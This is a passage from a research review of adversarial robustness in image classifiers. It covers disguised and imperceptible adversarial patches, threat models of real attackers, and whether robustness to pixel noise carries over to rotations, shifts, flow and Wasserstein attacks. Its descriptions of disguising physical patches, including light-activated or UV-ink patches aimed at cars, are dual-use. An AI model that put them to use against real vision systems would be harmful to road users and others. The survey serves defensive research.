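They also made disguised versions. In one, the patch had the outline of a peace sign, and the search kept its colours close to a tie-dye pattern by penalising the ℓ2 distance between them. Another way is to set a hard limit:

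‖p − p₀‖∞ < ε

where p is the patch and p₀ is the harmless design it should resemble. This is a norm ball around the sticker instead of the scene. A passer-by will see the sticker but may not be able to tell it from an ordinary one.

Disguising a patch limits the pixel values an attacker can choose. Brown and colleagues found that disguised patches kept much of their effectiveness, but had to be larger to fool the classifier as often as undisguised ones. They did not test whether people found the disguised patches less suspicious.

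An attacker can also search for a natural-looking design instead of starting with a fixed one, for example by considering only pictures that an image generator can produce. Similarly, the sign-like patterns that fooled production cars were designed to resemble logos and street art, and Eykholt and colleagues shaped their stickers like graffiti.

An attacker can also disguise a patch by using light to limit when it is visible. A projected patch disappears when the projector is switched off, and fluorescent ink can be hard to see until ultraviolet light reaches it. An attacker could in principle activate such a patch only when a particular car approaches. The patch would have to work within that short time, and it may be as conspicuous as any other patch while it is active.

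*IAP* (2025) goes furthest in trying to hide the patch. It chooses both the patch's position and its pixel changes so that people are unlikely to notice it. The study showed 28 people 20 pairs of images, each with an original and a patched version, and asked whether the left image, the right one, both or neither was adversarial. They correctly identified 4.2% of the IAP patches, compared with 94.5% of the patches made by another method. They all had a background in machine learning and most knew about adversarial examples, so they should have been good at this task.

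This is strong evidence that a patch can be imperceptible on a screen, but only if the attacker limits which pixel values the patch uses. Printing would probably destroy such faint changes because it alters nearly every pixel of a patch.

Inconspicuousness remains the least tested of the three demands. Participants in the *IAP* study knew they were looking for adversarial images, unlike a pedestrian passing a stop sign with stickers on it. A fair test would show people ordinary street scenes, give them some other task, and ask afterwards whether anything had seemed wrong.

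### Whether attackers need to hide

Gilmer and colleagues question why researchers demand imperceptibility at all. They distinguish five kinds of attacker by what each may submit:

- a given image with changes that nobody can distinguish from the original;
- a given image with any changes that preserve its content;
- any image that does not look suspicious;
- any image with the required content, such as an advertisement in a spam email;
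- any image whatsoever.

They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to meet the first condition, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video, but the viewers want the attacker to succeed and will tolerate cropping or a strange border. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. A driver with an adversarial number plate gains little if a person reviews the photograph whenever the software misreads it.

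Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can help an attacker by providing deniability and delaying discovery, but argue that an attacker who can't make an invisible change will usually make a visible one. The noise added to face photographs may come closest to a counterexample, since people want the pictures they share to look normal, but slightly visible noise would still be useful.

They illustrated the gap with the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which resists changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Changing only background pixels more than two pixels from the digit left it perfectly readable but reduced accuracy to 0%. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts and without access to its weights.

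An attacker may not need to alter anything. They can submit ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Many defences make this easier by lowering accuracy on unaltered images. For example, the ImageNet network that Li and colleagues certified against rotation mislabels more than half of unaltered photographs.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this argument. In his view, the number of possible errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. A defender should therefore weigh ordinary accuracy against robustness according to how often attacks are likely to occur. For one defended network, the loss of ordinary accuracy was worthwhile only if an attacker was present at least 7.1% of the time.

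Small perturbation sets can also be defended without assuming realistic attackers. To score a classifier on an altered image, a researcher needs to know the correct label, and asking people to label millions of images is impractical. If the change is small enough, the researcher can reuse the original image's label. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy originally meant the norm ball as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate for this reason. A classifier that mislabels such an image has made an indisputable error, whether or not anyone would attack it that way.

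I find no flaw in that logic, but it holds only while the inherited label is correct.

 

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, shows that the ℓ2 norm breaks this condition even at small distances. MNIST contains a seven and a nine that are only 3.21 apart in ℓ2 distance, while Hu and colleagues found that rotating a digit by 5° moves it 3.7 on average. An ℓ2 ball large enough to include a typical 5° rotation can therefore contain a different digit. Goodfellow prefers the ℓ∞ norm because it allows changes that are fairly large by other measures before the label is in doubt.

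The wider sets can serve as minimum tests in the same way, as long as their limits keep the correct label unchanged. Tilting a photograph of a dog does not change its label, and a small patch in the corner leaves the main object in view. The Wasserstein ball needs more care, because its original definition included images dimmed almost to black. Passing any of these tests does not show that a system is secure, since a real attacker can choose a change the test left out. Gilmer and colleagues therefore suggest training on some families of label-preserving changes and testing on others.

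## Whether robustness to one kind of change carries over to another

An attacker can choose a change that the defender did not prepare for. A robustness proof does not help against such a change, because it covers only its own perturbation set. PatchCleanser's guarantee, for example, does not extend to a tilted photograph, since every masked view still shows the tilt. Training might help more. Several studies have trained networks on one kind of change and attacked them with another, and the training gave some protection in some cases, gave none in others, and did harm in a few.

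### Pixel training against rotations and flow fields

Engstrom and colleagues ran their grid search of rotations and shifts on networks adversarially trained in the ℓ∞ ball. The figures are percentage accuracy.

| | Unaltered | Shifts only | Rotations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 99.3 | 89.8 | 71.0 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ training | 98.7 | 34.1 | 72.0 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 92.6 | 66.2 | 24.7 | 2.8 |
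| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training | 80.2 | 59.0 | 21.0 | 6.0 |

On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training made little difference to robustness against shifts and rotations. On MNIST, the ℓ∞-trained network did far worse than the network without ℓ∞ training. The whole gap comes from shifts, since the two networks were equally robust to rotations alone.

The design of the networks may explain part of that gap. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) used the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues and the same ranges of rotation and shift. Accuracy was 0.0% with standard training and 0.2% with ℓ∞ training, so ℓ∞ training could not have lowered it. The standard MNIST network of Engstrom and colleagues has a layer that averages features over the whole image, which helps with shifts. If their ℓ∞-trained network lacked that layer, the comparison overstates the harm from ℓ∞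 training.

The networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained against rotations and shifts were not robust to ℓ∞ attacks either, with 0.0% accuracy under attack on both datasets.

ℓ∞ training did change how well gradients work. The gradient attack on angle and shift left the standard CIFAR-10 network with 62.7% accuracy but the ℓ∞-trained one with only 33.2%, although ten random tries hurt both about equally (20.1% and 19.4%). The training seems to have smoothed the loss surface without making the network any more robust to rotation.

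Xiao and colleagues tested their flow attack, stAdv, on 15 adversarially trained networks, alongside the fast gradient sign method and Carlini and Wagner's attack. The table shows the range of success rates.

| | Fast gradient sign | Carlini and Wagner | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1–9% | 1–5% | 28–50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5–23% | 8–21% | 30–49% |

The comparison favours stAdv because stAdv has no fixed limit on the size of the change. But the figures are probably too low, because Xiao and colleagues appear to have made the images against undefended networks and then shown them to the defended ones. An attacker with access to the defended network would probably do better. Xiao and colleagues found this with a different defence, which blurs each image before classifying it. Blurring restored accuracy on stAdv images to between 45% and 80%, but stAdv succeeded almost every time once they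 attacked the blur and the network together.

A network that resists one spatial change may not resist another. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) tested networks with rotation built into their filters. On MNIST, one such design, H-Nets, did worse than an ordinary network under rotation attacks but tended to do better under stAdv, perhaps because stAdv bends outlines, which rotates small pieces of them. On CIFAR-10, another design did better than an ordinary network under rotations but slightly worse under shifts.

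### Robustness and the Wasserstein ball

The most encouraging result comes from *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*. Wong and colleagues used a Wasserstein attack on a CIFAR-10 network trained to be provably robust to ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255. At a Wasserstein radius of 0.1, its accuracy fell from 66% to 61%, while a standard network's fell to 3%. On MNIST, an ℓ∞-certified network was also more robust to the attack than a standard one.

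The proof cannot explain this, because a Wasserstein ball of that radius contains images in which every pixel changes by far more than 2/255. A more likely explanation is that the attack was weak. Hu and colleagues lowered the accuracy of a Wasserstein-trained network far more with their stronger attack, but they did not try it on the ℓ∞-certified one, so the 61% is an upper bound, and the true figure may be far lower.

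Hu and colleagues also tested whether training against Wasserstein attacks helps with ordinary shifts, rotations and blur. They applied the same change to every image, without searching for the worst one. Accuracy is in per cent.

| | MNIST, standard | MNIST, Wasserstein | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.9 | 92.8 | 94.8 | 84.4 |
| Shift by 10% | 85.8 | 82.3 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
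| Shift by 20% | 48.3 | 49.3 | 93.6 | 81.7 |
| Rotation by 10° | 97.7 | 88.7 | 86.6 | 81.3 |
| Rotation by 20° | 91.9 | 79.1 | 64.1 | 70.6 |
| Blur, 3 pixels | 98.6 | 88.0 | 35.1 | 69.5 |
| Blur, 7 pixels | 62.4 | 58.4 | 15.4 | 24.7 |

Hu and colleagues count only blur on CIFAR-10 as a success, though results for the 20° rotation improved as well. Blurring spreads each pixel's mass over its neighbours, which is close to what a Wasserstein attack does, so a gain on blur makes sense. For smaller rotations on CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein-trained network is less accurate than the standard one mainly because it starts ten points lower. A 10° rotation lowered its accuracy by 3 points and the standard network's by 8. On MNIST the training didn't help in this way, and a 20° rotation lowered the Wasserstein-trained network's accuracy by about twice as much as the standard network's.

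### Why one kind of robustness can cost another

Tramèr and Boneh constructed a simple classification task in which the conflict between ℓ∞ changes and spatial changes is nearly unavoidable. Each image has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature x₀ and d weak features:

x₀ ~ N(y, 1/α²)  and  x₁, …, x_d ~ N(yη, 1), with η = α/√d

N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. If α = 2 and d = 784, then η is 0.07. A single weak feature then has the right sign only 53% of the time, but the sum of all 784 has the right sign 97.7% of the time, as does x₀ alone.

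An ℓ∞ attacker who can change every value by up to 2η, or 0.14, can turn the mean of each weak feature from yη to −yη, which reduces the accuracy of the sum to 2.3%. The accuracy of the strong feature, x₀, hardly falls and is still 95.7%. A classifier therefore has to rely on x₀ to resist ℓ∞ changes.

A spatial attacker defeats that classifier by moving x₀ elsewhere and leaving a weak feature in its place. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 49 possible positions. If the classifier ignores all 49, it can no longer use x₀ and is vulnerable to the ℓ∞ attack again. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for every classifier, the error rate averaged over the two attacks is at least ½, the error rate of guessing, minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N.

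The proof depends on two properties of the task that photographs lack. The weak features are interchangeable, so a rotation or shift only moves x₀. Once moved, x₀ is hard to find, because a value near +1 or −1 is ordinary for a weak feature. In a photograph, a dog that moves three pixels to the left is as recognisable as before. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their data are much simpler than real images, and suggest that networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics with similar properties.

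Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, prove a related result for random transformations, which nobody has chosen to do harm. Their strong feature is right with probability p and stays in place, while the transformation cycles the weak features around it, much as a quarter turn leaves the centre of an image fixed. The theorem amounts to

(1 − p) · spatial accuracy + p · accuracy under ℓ∞ attack ≤ p

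If p is 0.6, a classifier with 95% spatial accuracy can have at most 37% accuracy under attack. If p is 0.9, the limit is 89%, so the two kinds of accuracy hardly conflict. The proof in the supplement to *Can we have it all?* assumes that d is large and that the attack changes each value by at most 4/√d, which is just enough to reverse the mean of every weak feature.

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives a more concrete mechanism, starting from linear classifiers. A linear classifier gives every cyclic shift of an image the same score only if all its weights are equal, which means it can use only the image's average brightness. If such a classifier has to distinguish a white dot from a black dot, each one pixel in size, on a mid-grey 32-by-32 image, the two images differ in total brightness by 1, on a scale where black is 0 and white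 is 1. An attacker can then reach the boundary between the classes by changing each pixel by 0.5/1024, about an eighth of the smallest step an 8-bit file can store. If the dot never moved, a classifier could use that pixel alone, and the attacker would have to change it by 0.5. The paper extends the argument to infinitely wide neural networks, which in some simple cases also separate the classes with a linear boundary. Ordinary networks are neither linear nor infinitely wide, so the mechanism may be much weaker in practice.

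Kamath and colleagues' experiments agree with the theory. As they trained networks on wider ranges of random rotation, the networks changed their labels less often under rotation and more often under PGD. Raising ε in adversarial training had the opposite effect. Both results held on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They measured robustness as the share of images whose predicted label stays the same, with rotations of up to 180°. This is a poor measure on MNIST because a 6 turned upside down should get a different label.

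### Training against several sets at once

A defender can train for both kinds of robustness. Tramèr and Boneh tried two versions of adversarial training, both of which run one attack per perturbation set on every training image. The "max" version trains only on the altered image with the highest loss, and the "avg" version trains on all of them. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) describes a third version, which builds a single altered image by choosing the most damaging kind of change at each step of the attack. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that running a separate attack for each set multiplies the computation needed for training by the number of sets.

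The first two columns of the next table give the percentage accuracy of separate networks, each tested against the attack it was trained to resist. The third and fourth columns give the accuracy of a single network trained with "max". In the third, the attacker uses whichever of the two attacks works on the image, and in the fourth, the attacker mixes them.

| | ℓ∞ network | Rotation and shift network | "Max" network, either attack | "Max" network, mixed attack |
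|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.4 | 94.6 | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.0 | about 83 | 65.7 | 56.0 |

If there were no conflict and the separate networks failed on the same images, one network could reach 91.4% and 71.0% in the third column. The actual shortfall is about eight points on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10, much smaller than in the theorem, where accuracy falls nearly to guessing. Some of this shortfall may come from the training method. When borders are filled with black, a rotated CIFAR-10 picture has black corners, so a defender could send pictures with black corners to the rotation network and the rest to the ℓ∞ network. Tramèr and Boneh point out that this rule would match the separate networks' average accuracy over the two attacks, but "avg" training did not find it.

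The rule would probably fail against the mixed attack, which divides one budget between two kinds of change. At an even split, the attacker may rotate by up to 15°, shift by up to 1.5 pixels and add noise of up to ε/2. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for a linear classifier, mixing noise from two norm balls is no stronger than using the better of the two, but that mixing ℓ∞ noise with rotations and shifts is stronger on their toy data. Real networks behaved similarly on CIFAR-10, where mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise lowered accuracy by 3 points (61.1% to 58.0%), compared with 10 for mixing noise and rotation.

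Engstrom and colleagues let the attacker use the whole range of rotations and shifts and add ℓ∞ noise. Together, these lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of the drops each caused alone. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) also trained networks for this combined attack, and found it critical to alternate between kinds of change during training. Networks trained with its best method did worse than specialised networks on every test except the combined one.

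Kamath and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that training a model for one set of changes and then the other does not make it robust to both. In their results below, the random rotations go up to 180° in either direction, and the PGD perturbations are limited to 8/255.

| Training | Unaltered | PGD | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9 | 0.1 | 34.0 |
| Rotations | 85.0 | 0.0 | 83.8 |
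| PGD | 80.1 | 44.9 | 33.1 |
| PGD, then rotations | 85.5 | 0.0 | 84.0 |
| Rotations, then PGD | 81.0 | 45.8 | 33.2 |
| Both at once | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.7 |
| Rotations, then CuSP | 66.6 | 37.2 | 63.0 |

The second stage of training erased the robustness gained in the first. CuSP, the paper's own method, adds adversarial noise to randomly rotated images and increases both in stages, the rotation from 120° to 180° and the noise from 2/255 to 8/255. It beat plain joint training on all three measures, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 26 points lower than with standard training. PGD training alone lowered accuracy under random rotation by only about a point, so in these figures the conflict appears mainly when one network is trained for both kinds of robustness.

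Joint training can also make a network appear more robust than it is. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, and it seemed to resist all three until gradient-free attacks cut its accuracy to about 50%. They traced the problem to the first layer, which had learned to discard pixel values below the ℓ∞ limit. This does defend against ℓ∞ noise on a black background, but an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels above the threshold. PGD misses these attacks because the gradient is zero below the threshold. A crossed test that relies on gradients alone can miss them too.

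### Changes that nobody trained for

Training on more perturbation sets doesn't help with a change the defender never thought of. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* therefore introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that tests ImageNet networks on changes not used in their training, including four new attacks. It found that existing defences gave little robustness to them, and that the usual ℓ∞ tests measure only a narrow part of robustness. An earlier study by the same group found, according to Tramèr and Boneh, that training ImageNet networks on only one of ℓ∞, ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks did not make them robust to the other two.

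*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) looks instead for one perturbation set wide enough to cover many kinds of change. It trains on the worst images within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. A slightly bent image and a slightly noisy one can both be close to the original in LPIPS, whereas a small norm ball usually contains only the noisy one. How well the method works depends on how closely LPIPS matches what people see. A conspicuous patch would probably fall outside any reasonable limit. The paper also mentions a rival method that resists unseen changes by refusing to classify some images.

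Hu and colleagues see a choice between defending against narrow and wide sets of image changes. Rotations and shifts form a narrow set, which a defender can train for effectively but has to anticipate. The Wasserstein ball is much wider, so it requires less foresight but is harder to defend against. Their results on shifts and rotations suggest that current training covers too small a radius to benefit from that width.

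### More data and larger models

Recent models train on far more images than any of the networks above, and this might bring broad robustness without special training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used six groups of changes: random perturbations, two kinds of geometric mask drawn over the picture, manipulations with added objects, common corruptions such as blur, and artistic renditions. The failure rate is the share of correctly classified images that a model mislabels after the change, averaged over the groups. It followed

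failure rate = 55.5 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

in per cent. Across the whole range, an 18,000-fold increase in data, the fitted rate falls only from 36% to 23%. A tenfold increase in model size went with a drop of 13.4 points, compared with 3.2 for a tenfold increase in data. Larger models also tend to have more training data (the correlation was 0.59), so each figure includes some of the other's effect.

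The best model, DINOv2-G, had a failure rate of 10.3%. According to the fitted line, a model would need about 200 trillion training images to reach that rate, so something besides the amount of data must contribute. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest careful data selection, because DINOv2's training images were curated and many models trained on unfiltered web pictures did worse than the amount of data would predict. SigLIP models, trained on about 155 times as much data as DINOv2-G, came close to its failure rate but did not match it.

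The robustness that ResNet-50 networks gained from fine-tuning on masked images carried over to masks with different shapes but not to masks with different colours, so even a small difference from the training set could remove it. Six people shown masked pictures from ten classes stayed above 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty.

None of the six groups includes rotations, flow fields or Wasserstein attacks, and none of the changes used the model's gradients. Zimmerli and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 study of ℓ∞ attacks that do use gradients. In that study, robustness rises with data and model size but levels off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fool people.

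The earlier results for patches and shifts are mixed. In tests by Cools and colleagues, models trained on more data tended to resist patches better, but Shifman and Weiss found that OpenCLIP was no more stable under one-pixel shifts than the much older ResNet-50.
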